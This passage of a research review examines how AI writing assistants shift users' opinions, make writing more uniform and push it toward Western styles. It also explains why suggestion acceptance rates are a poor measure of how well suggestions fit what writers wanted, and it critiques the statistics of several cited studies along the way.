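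The warning's failure is good evidence that a general caution before writing offers little protection. It is weaker evidence about whether being aware of the slant helps, because someone who has read a warning may still not recognise the slant in a particular suggestion. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to see the warning next to the suggestion, while they are writing.

The experiment could also have missed a partial benefit from the warning. If its 1,097 participants were divided equally among control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, each group had about 274 people. That is enough to detect a warning that eliminates a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, but one that removed only a third of the shift could easily go undetected.

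A different weakness of the debriefing was that it didn't present the arguments the assistant had left out. A woman who learns that her assistant was biased against the death penalty still has the constitutional argument it gave her, and she may reasonably think that argument is sound. A debriefing that also presented the opposing arguments might have more effect on her opinion.

Warnings also made no clear difference to how people treated a finished AI paragraph. In a follow-up experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 669 British adults wrote about political propositions and received an AI version of each text. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI version, and again before choosing between it and their own paragraph. One notice said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change.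 Another said that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third mentioned all four effects.

Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the notices changed either rate significantly. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference, and that writers may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. People in the main study had disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, rating their acceptance of it at 35 out of 100 on average.

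Writers may well be making such a trade, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they failed to notice the exaggeration. They could know that AI tends to exaggerate opinions without seeing that it has exaggerated theirs in a particular paragraph. The groups were also fairly small, with 154 to 185 writers and three paragraphs each, so a rise in editing from 23% to 28% could have gone undetected.

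Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". This precaution doesn't depend on his spotting a bias. He can also compare the finished text with his notes, which are more reliable than his memory.

### Defending answers one never gave

Psychologists have studied a more drastic failure to notice, which they call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then showed them a face and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials it was secretly the face they had rejected, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment,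 according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed versions with the opposite meaning, next to the participant's original ratings. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out some of these answers and explain them.

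Participants corrected about half of the reversed answers, but 69% of them left at least one of their two reversed answers uncorrected. Many then argued coherently for the view they had rejected minutes earlier. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

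One explanation resembles self-perception theory. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports two experiments with altered political surveys, suggests that people take the answers in front of them as evidence of what they think, because otherwise they must have made several large mistakes. Participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in the other. The researchers suspect that the first rate was lower because participants found it harder to imagine that experiment's trick, a paper survey that changed within seconds.

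A person who doesn't object may still have noticed something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and justify their choice, and sometimes showed them the rejected answer in its place. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had reported no swaps described the trick afterwards. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) studied political opinions in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* and found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't detect the change. The alterations did not affect how people intended to vote, in contrast to earlier results from Sweden.

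These experiments show that a fluent defence of a statement is poor evidence that the speaker held that view beforehand. A writer who can explain why she agrees with a suggested sentence may have found her reasons after reading it. But the detection rates don't apply to inline suggestions, because nobody deceives the writer about what she chose. She sees the grey text and knows when she presses Tab that the assistant wrote it. If she agrees with it, she may have changed her mind for reasons she endorses.

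Rewritten drafts are a closer parallel. For example, a grammar edit changed the conclusion of the essay on self-driving cars. A writer who had asked only for grammar corrections would have good reason to assume the argument was still their own, and might defend the new version if a teacher asked about it.

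## When shared suggestions make people's writing more alike

When many people use the same assistant, their texts can become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. This is separate from a shift in the average opinion. Suppose three residents would rate a congestion charge −2, 0 and +2. If an assistant moves each of their posts up by one point, the posts express −1, +1 and +3. The average rises, but the posts are as far apart as before. If the posts instead express −1, 0 and +1, the differences halve but the average stays the same, so a study that compares only averages would miss the change.

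### A simple model of the pull

Let x be a writer's prior preference on such a scale, and s the position in the suggestion. After seeing the suggestion, the writer expresses a new position, x′:

x′ = x + λ(s − x)

The pull, λ, is how far the writer moves toward the suggestion, as a fraction of the distance between them. It is 0 for someone who ignores the suggestion and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. With λ = 0.2, a writer at −2 who sees a suggestion at +2 moves a fifth of the four-point distance, to −1.2.

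If five writers at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 all see that suggestion, they end at −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2, and their average rises from 0 to 0.4. Because s is the same for everyone, it drops out of the difference between any two writers, and each difference shrinks to 1 − λ, or 80%, of its original size. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shrinks to (1 − λ)², or 64%, of its original value, from 2 to 1.28.

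A suggestion at 0 would have left the average unchanged and reduced the variance by the same amount. Even a perfectly balanced assistant can therefore make people's writing more alike if it offers everyone the same text.

If the assistant instead offers each writer exactly what they would have written, s equals x and nobody moves. Everyone could accept every word without any loss of variety. Most assistants presumably fall between these extremes. Suppose the suggestions vary as much as the writers do, and r is the correlation between the two. With λ = 0.2, the new variance as a share of the old is:

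0.64 + 0.04 + 0.32r

If suggestions vary at random, with no correlation to what each person would have written alone (r = 0), 68% of the variance in people's writing remains, only slightly more than with a single shared suggestion. At a correlation of 0.5, 84% remains, and at a perfect correlation, all of it does. When suggestions influence writing only weakly, variety depends much more on how well they match what each person would have written than on whether they differ from one another.

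Assistants that take opposite sides can push groups apart. Suppose supporters of the charge average +1 and use an assistant that suggests +3, while opponents average −1 and use one that suggests −3. With the same pull, the groups move to +1.4 and −1.4, and the gap between them grows from 2 points to 2.8. Each group still becomes more uniform, as its variance falls to 64% of its original value. But if the variance within each group was 1 to begin with, the variance of everyone together rises from 2 to 2.6.

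People also differ in how far a suggestion moves them. If two writers start at −1 and see a suggestion at +2, but one ignores it and the other moves a third of the way, they end up one point apart. Real texts also vary in topic, argument and phrasing, and a suggestion may affect some of these more strongly than others.

### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran an early test of assistants that were not told to take a side. They hired 38 experienced freelance writers and collected 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations. They had to do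 this at least five times per assisted essay, but they could reject every suggestion.

The researchers used another model to reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of each list overlapped with that of lists from other essays on the same topic. They also counted distinct five-word phrases as a share of all five-word phrases, and distinct key points as a share of all key points.

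| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (0 to 1) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four cut-offs the researchers tried. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in either other group, while the GPT-3 essays were not significantly more or less alike than those written alone. Similarity rose by about 8% with InstructGPT. Many of the repeated phrases echoed the essay question. For example, "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and six times in those written alone.

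Only InstructGPT reduced variety, probably because its suggestions were more alike. Its five continuations for the same request overlapped almost twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 compared with 0.11). In the pull model, writers using InstructGPT were moving towards more similar values of s. The amount of accepted text does not explain the difference, because InstructGPT and GPT-3 each supplied about a third of the text.

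Padmakumar and He used keystroke logs to separate the writers' words from the model's and check whether people also typed more similar text themselves. The writers' own five-word phrases were about as varied with either model as without one, while the phrases from InstructGPT were more repetitive. The key points writers contributed were also about equally similar with both models. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's text and that the writers' own contributions were unaffected.

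Five-word phrases are a narrow test, though, because a writer who reads a suggestion about animal welfare may make the same point without repeating any of its phrases. The comparison of key points covers ideas, but it compares only the two assisted groups, so it would miss any influence the two models shared. The topic counts from Bhat and colleagues and the self-descriptions in Poddar and colleagues' study suggest that people do take up topics from suggestions they don't insert.

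### More varied suggestions

If similar suggestions make people's writing more alike, varied suggestions should reduce the effect. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that giving some writers story ideas from a model improved their individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended this experiment with 300 plots generated by a model that adopted ten different personas. Access to these plots did not reduce the variety of the stories.

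Random variation in the suggestions barely helped in the earlier calculation because that calculation used a pull of 0.2. Someone who builds a story on a ready-made plot may have a pull close to 1. At that point the stories vary as much as the plots do, so ten people who adopt the same plot write ten versions of one story.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tested newer models with people writing opinion and creative essays. Participants wrote alone, with feedback from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 in a chat window, or with both models in different roles, such as one raising counterarguments and the other commenting on evidence. The average similarity of the essays' key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

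The small increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065), so it is uncertain whether the second assistant helped. Even if it did, the experiment cannot show whether the second model or the division of roles was responsible. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, which could have made the groups less comparable.

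How much variety is lost may also depend on the stage at which people get help. In experiments on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety fell mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people came up with the ideas and used AI only for other parts of the work, groups with more diverse language backgrounds still wrote more varied metaphors.

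### Indian and American writers

A shared suggestion can be closer to one group's usual writing than to another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied this with 60 participants in India and 58 in the United States. They randomly assigned people in each country to write with or without inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and composed an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

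The hidden prompt did not mention any country, but the first food the assistant suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The average cosine similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less.

The researchers then trained a program to recognise whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for essays written with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program could usually tell the two apart even when they had used suggestions.

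For the e-mails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. The samples were small (53 and 65 e-mails), but the fall is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Requests for leave seldom mention food or festivals, so the change must have gone beyond replacing Indian dishes and festivals with Western ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays when only one group had the assistant, because cosine similarity does not show which group's writing had shifted. Indian essays written with suggestions were closer to unassisted American essays than unassisted Indian essays were (d = 0.22). American essays written with suggestions shifted less towards unassisted Indian essays (d = 0.12).

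The pull model predicts this pattern if the suggestions are nearer to American writing. If the average Indian style is at 0 on a scale, the average American style at 10 and the suggestion at 8, a pull of 0.2 moves Indian writers with the assistant 1.6 points towards the American style, but American writers only 0.4 points towards the Indian style. However, Indian participants also took more of their text from the assistant, and a stronger pull on them could produce the same pattern even if the suggestions lay midway between the two styles. The list of first suggestions favours the first explanation, that the suggestions lean Western, but both may contribute.

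Better grammar could also have made the essays more alike, because most Indian participants were not native English speakers. To check this, the researchers ran the essays through a grammar checker with its spelling rules turned off. Errors fell by similar amounts in both countries, and the fall was significant only for the Americans. If correction were the main cause, errors should have fallen more in the Indian essays. Better grammar is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although a grammar checker would not detect an assistant replacing correct but distinctively Indian phrasing.

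Readers can see some of the differences. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay about the festival written with suggestions mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Participants' choice of subject changed less clearly. Three of 36 Indian participants with the assistant chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of 24 without it. The share who chose Christmas was almost the same in both groups.

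### Thousands of pairs from a few dozen people

The p-value for the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (below 0.001) overstates the certainty of the result. The unassisted average rests on 2,784 similarity scores, but only 53 people wrote the essays. The scores compare each of the 24 Indians with each of the 29 Americans on four topics, so one Indian participant with an unusual style would lower 116 scores. The statistical test treats all the scores as separate observations, much as Jakesch and colleagues treated sentences by the same person.

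Averaging the scores still gives a reasonable estimate of similarity. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers can repeatedly shuffle participants between the groups and check how often a difference as large as the real one appears. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* used this kind of test, shuffling whole essays instead of pairs. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the e-mail result is more convincing than the tiny p-value because each person wrote only one e-mail.

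### Variation in 880,000 texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports that rewriting by a language model reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. This main result comes from an experiment on 2,000 texts. Most of the more than 880,000 texts analysed in the paper belong to a separate study of how published writing changed over time.

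The researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how the variance of a combined complexity score changed under two of the rewriting instructions. The changes are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
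| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, significantly in ten. In the other comparison, Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. In the pull model, a fall of 21% corresponds to a pull of about 0.11, and a fall of 50% to a pull of about 0.29. As in the editing study by Abdulhai and colleagues, differences in who chooses to use AI cannot explain the result, but the writers had no chance to reject the new versions.

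Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewritten texts kept their core content, since 87% of the cosine similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. This shows that the subject matter stayed much the same, though the conclusions could still have changed. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, found that the embeddings of edited essays moved in a common direction, so editing may not always preserve content as well.

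The observational study covers about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,000 computer-science abstracts, all from 2018 onwards. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance in the texts' complexity and used detection software to estimate the share written by AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections.

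This timing fits an effect of AI, but some details fit less well. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release. Only the Patch articles showed a significant sudden drop at the release, and few local reporters could have adopted ChatGPT that quickly. The monthly share of AI-written text helped to predict later variance in the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not significantly in the Patch articles. The Reddit model used 20 months of past values of both series, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from 83 months of data. A model that flexible can easily fit chance patterns. Changes in who was posting or in editorial policy could also have affected the variance.

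Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides traits such as the writer's age, gender and political affiliation. Programs that predicted these traits from people's writing were about six points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, when given rewritten versions. But the researchers had trained these programs on the original texts. If rewriting makes everyone sound older, such a program will misclassify young writers even if the differences between young and old remain. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate program on the essays written with suggestions.

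### An experiment that found no loss of variety

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did not find that access to AI made students' essays more alike. In the experiment, 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of them did. Detection software attributed 22 percentage points more of this group's text to AI than of the control group's. The average similarity between essays was 0.788 in the control group and only 0.003 higher in the group with AI access.

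Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions allow many different answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions in Padmakumar and He's study were at least as open. There may also have been little variety to lose, since all students writing on a subject received the same introductory text. Students most often asked the AI to explain concepts, and only 29% of those with access had it draft text. If 70% of a group uses AI, only about half of the pairs consist of two users, which dilutes any effect. Comparing the two full groups does avoid the selection problem, though.

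One null result is unsurprising when the typical effect is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.33. The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object.

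### Repeated use, and writing without the tool

The loss of variety could grow with repeated use. If each round starts where the last one ended, a pull of 0.2 towards the same suggestion leaves 64% of the variance after one round, 41% after two and 11% after five, and the variance approaches zero as the rounds continue.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically that this need not happen if writers keep a preferred style of their own. They describe a style by how often a writer uses particular words and constructions. In their model, each writer moves towards a blend of the preferred style and the assistant's style, and settles at:

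(1 − λ) · preferred style + λ · assistant's style

On a simple scale with λ = 0.2, the variance then stays at 64% of its original value however long people use the assistant. If the assistant is no longer available, people drift back to their preferred styles and the variance returns to its original value.

Thejaswi and colleagues also consider a shared assistant that its developer keeps retraining on its users' texts. If the assistant influences everyone equally, its style ends up at a weighted average of their preferred styles. With equal weights, the writers' average style returns to the average of their preferred styles, but their texts remain just as close together as with an assistant that never changes. An assistant that learns separately from each user can preserve more of the differences between writers. These results describe an idealized population, and the simulations use invented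 data.

Three experiments tested what people produce once they no longer have the tool. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week. About half used ChatGPT on the middle five days, when their ideas were more creative and more alike. A month after the experiment, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users were no more creative than the others, but the average similarity of their ideas was still 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the control group.

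If this lasts, the assistant has changed which ideas people come up with, and they will not regain variety just by stopping using it. But the groups had only about 30 students each, and the same people again appear in many pairs. The gap was also smaller on the seventh day (0.36 compared with 0.33), when the students had just stopped using ChatGPT. If the effect were a fading habit, the gap should have been larger then than later, although the tasks differed.

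*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) tested 460 people on similar tasks in a single session. Some saw a list of ideas from a model, others saw general strategies for finding ideas, and a control group saw neither. While the help was available, the three groups' ideas were about equally varied, possibly because each person in the first group saw seven ideas picked at random from a pool of 20 for the given object. In a later round without help, those who had seen the strategies produced more similar ideas than the others, perhaps because a general strategy is easier to reuse than a particular idea.

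In the third experiment, Contractor and Reyes had students write another essay a week later without AI, and again found almost no difference in similarity. Since access to AI had not made the first essays more alike, this result does not show that variety returns once lost. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some carry-over when they combined follow-up studies, but there were few such studies and the finding is tentative, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

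## What accepting a suggestion shows about a writer's preferences

An assistant that offered all writers exactly what they would have written alone would leave the variety in their writing intact. A high acceptance rate may look like a sign that an assistant comes close to this. People are free to ignore a suggestion, so when they press Tab, it seems natural to conclude that the model had enough information about them to predict what they wanted to say.

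The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The writer read the suggestion and judged it before accepting it.
2. The writer accepted it because it matched what they wanted to say.
3. The writer already wanted to say this before the suggestion appeared.
4. The match came from information about this particular writer.

Any of them can be false, and the log will still record the same press of the Tab key.

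### Accepting before reading

One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues, P1, began pressing Tab to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. Programmers do something similar. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) divides the sessions of 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code at the cursor, into activities such as writing new code and checking a suggestion. The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, because they wanted to see it with code highlighting or find out where it was leading. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they checked before accepting. The researchers conclude that this habit inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting only suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

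Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested attention more directly. They gave 55 students on a first-year programming course an assistant that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down when the student needed to count up. Students who used Tab to accept a larger share of all suggestions also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation is expected, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the errors. But better-fitting suggestions alone would not explain why these students accepted more of the wrong ones.

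### Accepting something other than a match

Writers who do read a suggestion may accept it for several reasons, and the interviews by Bhat and colleagues contain examples of most of them. Participant P7 found the first suggestions close to their own thinking, but said the sentences they accepted "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically". P10 treated a suggestion as a default. P4 found judging a sentence less work than composing one. P14 accepted points they agreed with but had not thought of, and P16 would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. P1 felt that a suggestion had partly changed their mind. P5 disliked the assistant's opinions but accepted a few suggestions just to see how it worked, and was already thinking about how to delete them.

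Outside such experiments, a writer may accept a suggestion because it matches what they already wanted to say, because they find it tolerable, because it saves effort, because it gives them a new idea, or because it has changed their preference. Only the first of these is evidence that the suggestion closely fit the writer's prior preferences.

Suppose a model's suggestions match the text a writer intended 20% of the time, and writers accept 90% of the matches and 30% of the other suggestions. Out of every 100 suggestions, writers would accept 18 that match and 24 that don't, so most accepted suggestions would differ from what the writer intended.

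| | Shown | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 20 | 18 |
| Other suggestions | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 42 |

The acceptance rate is 42%, more than twice the rate at which the model matched the intended text. Only 18 of the 42 accepted suggestions (43%) matched that text.

If writers accepted only 10% of the other suggestions, the acceptance rate would fall to 26%, and 69% of the accepted suggestions would be matches. If they accepted 60%, the rate would rise to 66%, but only 27% of the accepted suggestions would be matches. The model predicts the writer equally well in all three cases.

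For the same reason, nobody can work backwards from an acceptance rate without knowing how tolerant the writers are. If they accept 90% of matches and a share b of everything else, then:

match rate = (acceptance rate − b) / (0.9 − b)

With an acceptance rate of 42%, the match rate is 40% if b is 0.1, 20% if b is 0.3, and 4% if b is 0.4.

Tolerance also depends on the program's design. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, had 156 people write e-mails with lists of one, three or six suggestions. People accepted a suggestion from 10% of the lists with one suggestion, 15% of those with three and 19% of those with six. A longer list is more likely to contain the phrase a writer had in mind, but also more likely to contain one the writer finds merely acceptable.

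A suggestion's length also affects whether writers accept it. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally designed Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *When to Show a Suggestion?* that using acceptance to decide which suggestions to display can lower their quality.

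Some companies and researchers therefore use stricter measures. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) defines a "strong acceptance rate", which leaves out suggestions that the programmer later deletes or largely rewrites. In the example above, suppose writers later rewrite 8 of the 24 accepted suggestions that were not matches, and none of the 18 that were. Matches then make up 18 of the remaining 34, or 53%, instead of 43%. The stricter measure removes suggestions that people regret accepting, but it keeps those they merely tolerate and have no reason to change.

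### When the suggestion moves the preference

A suggestion can also come to fit a writer's position because reading it moves her towards it. In the pull model, suppose a woman's position is x = 2, the suggestion is at s = 4 and λ is 0.25, so reading the suggestion moves her a quarter of the way towards it. Her tolerance is 1.6, meaning she accepts any text within 1.6 points of her position. The suggestion is 2 points away before she reads it, which is outside her tolerance. Reading it moves her to 2.5, so it is then 1.5 points away and she accepts it.

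The suggestion is 2 points from her original preference, so she would refuse it if reading it left that preference unchanged. But reading it moves her to 2 + 0.25 × (4 − 2) = 2.5. The distance is now 1.5, which is within her tolerance, so she accepts.

If a researcher asked her then whether the sentence was close enough to her view, she could honestly say yes. Her answer and the log would both accurately reflect her current preference, at 2.5, but neither would show that she would have rejected the sentence a few seconds earlier.

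More generally, she accepts a suggestion if (1 − λ) times the original distance is no greater than her tolerance. The pull therefore raises the largest original distance at which she accepts from 1.6 points to 1.6 / 0.75, or about 2.13. If writers' starting distances were spread evenly from 0 to 4 points, the share who accepted would rise from 40% to 53%, even though the suggestions were no closer to what anyone had originally wanted.

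The example assumes that the pull takes effect before the writer decides and that her tolerance stays the same. No experiment has measured either assumption directly. The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how large the pull could be. With the favourable assistant, the average answer moved about 18% of the way to the favourable end of the scale. A pull of 0.18 would extend the range of acceptable suggestions by about a fifth. But that shift followed a whole session, and a single suggestion presumably has a weaker pull. The effect is therefore more likely to matter late in a text, when earlier suggestions have already moved the writer.

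People are imperfect judges of their own preferences, so asking them beforehand what they want has limits too. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of e-mail scenarios and asked which e-mail they would rather have AI help them draft. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but urgency did not correlate with their choices. The effort of composing the e-mail did, with a correlation of 0.60. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and a rule based on behaviour predicted 61.3%.

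The gap is small, and the second rule's weights apparently came from the same choices it was used to predict. Participants also ranked urgency only slightly ahead of effort (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18). The study was about when people want help, not what they want to say. Still, the result is a reason to rely on what people write rather than on general statements about what they like.

An experiment could estimate how often suggestions match what writers would have typed anyway by withholding a random half of the suggestions. The estimate would be the share of withheld suggestions that agreed with what the writer typed next. Only suggestions shown earlier in the same text could have influenced that share.

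### A match without knowledge of the writer

Even a perfect match may show little about how much information a model has about the writer. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian and American writers, the hidden prompt included the essay topic. For the e-mail asking for leave, the most common three-word sequences in the suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". The model could have suggested these words to anyone, because requests for two weeks' leave are so similar.

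To show that a model's predictions use information about a particular writer, researchers need to compare them with those of a model that has no such information. Google could do this with Smart Compose by measuring how much the small model trained on a user's own mail improved predictions on stored e-mails.

Writers also supply information as they type. In the essays about public figures, the first celebrity the assistant suggested to Indian participants was never the one they wrote about. In examples from Agarwal and colleagues, the assistant suggested the right name only after the participant had typed more of the text. If someone types "Shah Ru" and accepts the rest of "Shah Rukh Khan", this shows that the model can complete a famous actor's name, but not that it had predicted whom this person admires.

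Participants accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a task, 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. The researchers propose that suggestions become more useful when the model has more context. But participants may also have grown tired or more trusting, as P1 did. By the last third, the text also contained phrases from the assistant, so the model was partly continuing its own writing. The acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

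### Indian and American acceptance rates

Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in a task, and Americans 19%, even though the model's first suggestions to the Indian participants for food and festivals were Western. The higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that the suggestions matched the Indian participants' preferences better.

Both averages are higher than the overall rate of 12.3% (1,476 of 12,015 suggestions) because they give every task the same weight. If one writer accepts 5 of 10 suggestions and another accepts 5 of 90, their average rate is 28%, but together they accepted 10%. The overall rate gives more weight to people who type for longer, because they see more suggestions.

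Language background is one possible reason for the difference between the countries. Someone writing in a second language may accept a phrase because it solves a wording problem, even if it doesn't say quite what they meant. Buschek and colleagues found acceptance rates of 17% among non-native speakers of English and 12% among native speakers. But the difference was clear only with lists of three or six suggestions, and was not significant with one suggestion at a time, as in an inline editor. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which people outside the West trusted AI more, which could raise acceptance whatever their first language.

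Only 36 Indians and 29 Americans used the assistant. The reported test (p < 0.001) treated each person's four tasks as independent. The standard error of the six-percentage-point difference is probably between about 2.4 points, which assumes that a person's four acceptance rates are unrelated, and about 4.7 points, which assumes that they are nearly the same. At the higher value, the difference could easily be due to chance.

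Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers take this as a sign that the original suggestions suited Indian participants less well. That would fit the argument that accepting a suggestion doesn't mean it matches the writer's preferences, but the evidence is weak.

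To test the difference, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the tasks, calculated both percentages in each, and ran a t-test as if the results were 100 separate measurements. This gave a very small p-value (below 0.001) and a large effect size (d = 0.91). But researchers can choose how many samples to draw, and drawing 10,000 would have made the test statistic about ten times as large without adding data from any more writers.

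An ordinary comparison of 144 tasks by Indian participants with 116 by Americans gives a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +16. That interval is probably too narrow, because each person completed four tasks. The experiment therefore does not establish that Indian participants edited more.

The measure also rises with the number of suggestions a writer accepts. Suppose every writer edits 15% of accepted suggestions. Someone who accepts five has a 56% chance of editing at least one, and someone who accepts six has a 62% chance. Buschek and colleagues avoided this problem by counting edits per accepted suggestion. They found little difference between non-native speakers, who edited 22%, and native speakers, who edited 20%.

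Third, Indian participants gained less productivity from each accepted suggestion. The assistant reduced average writing time by 35% in India and 30% in the United States, which was not a significant difference. But when Agarwal and colleagues divided each participant's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, the result was lower for Indians.

The speed used in this calculation includes words that people would have typed anyway, so the result does not isolate what the suggestions contributed. Suppose two people each type 0.3 words per second alone and gain 0.05 words per second from every suggestion they accept. One accepts four and reaches 0.5 words per second, or 0.125 per suggestion. The other accepts six and reaches 0.6, or 0.1 per suggestion. Every suggestion helped them equally, but the person who accepted more appears to benefit less from each. The researchers left out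 essays with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Even without the findings on editing and productivity, the acceptance figures undermine the inference that a model knows the preferences of writers who accept its suggestions. One group accepted more suggestions than the other, but there is no evidence that the model was better informed about that group. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the participants with the assistant would have written alone, so the groups can only be compared on average. Among Indian participants, 54% of those without the assistant wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with it. These groups had only 24 and 36 people, so the difference could be chance.

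### Dismissals within half a second

Acceptance rates can also understate how often suggestions match what writers already wanted to say, because writers may dismiss a suggestion before reading all of it. In the same experiment, participants dismissed 68.8% of the rejected suggestions within 500 milliseconds of their appearing. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, half a second is enough to read two words, and suggestions could be up to ten words long. Participants pressed the escape key for only 0.6% of all rejected suggestions and dismissed the rest by continuing to type.

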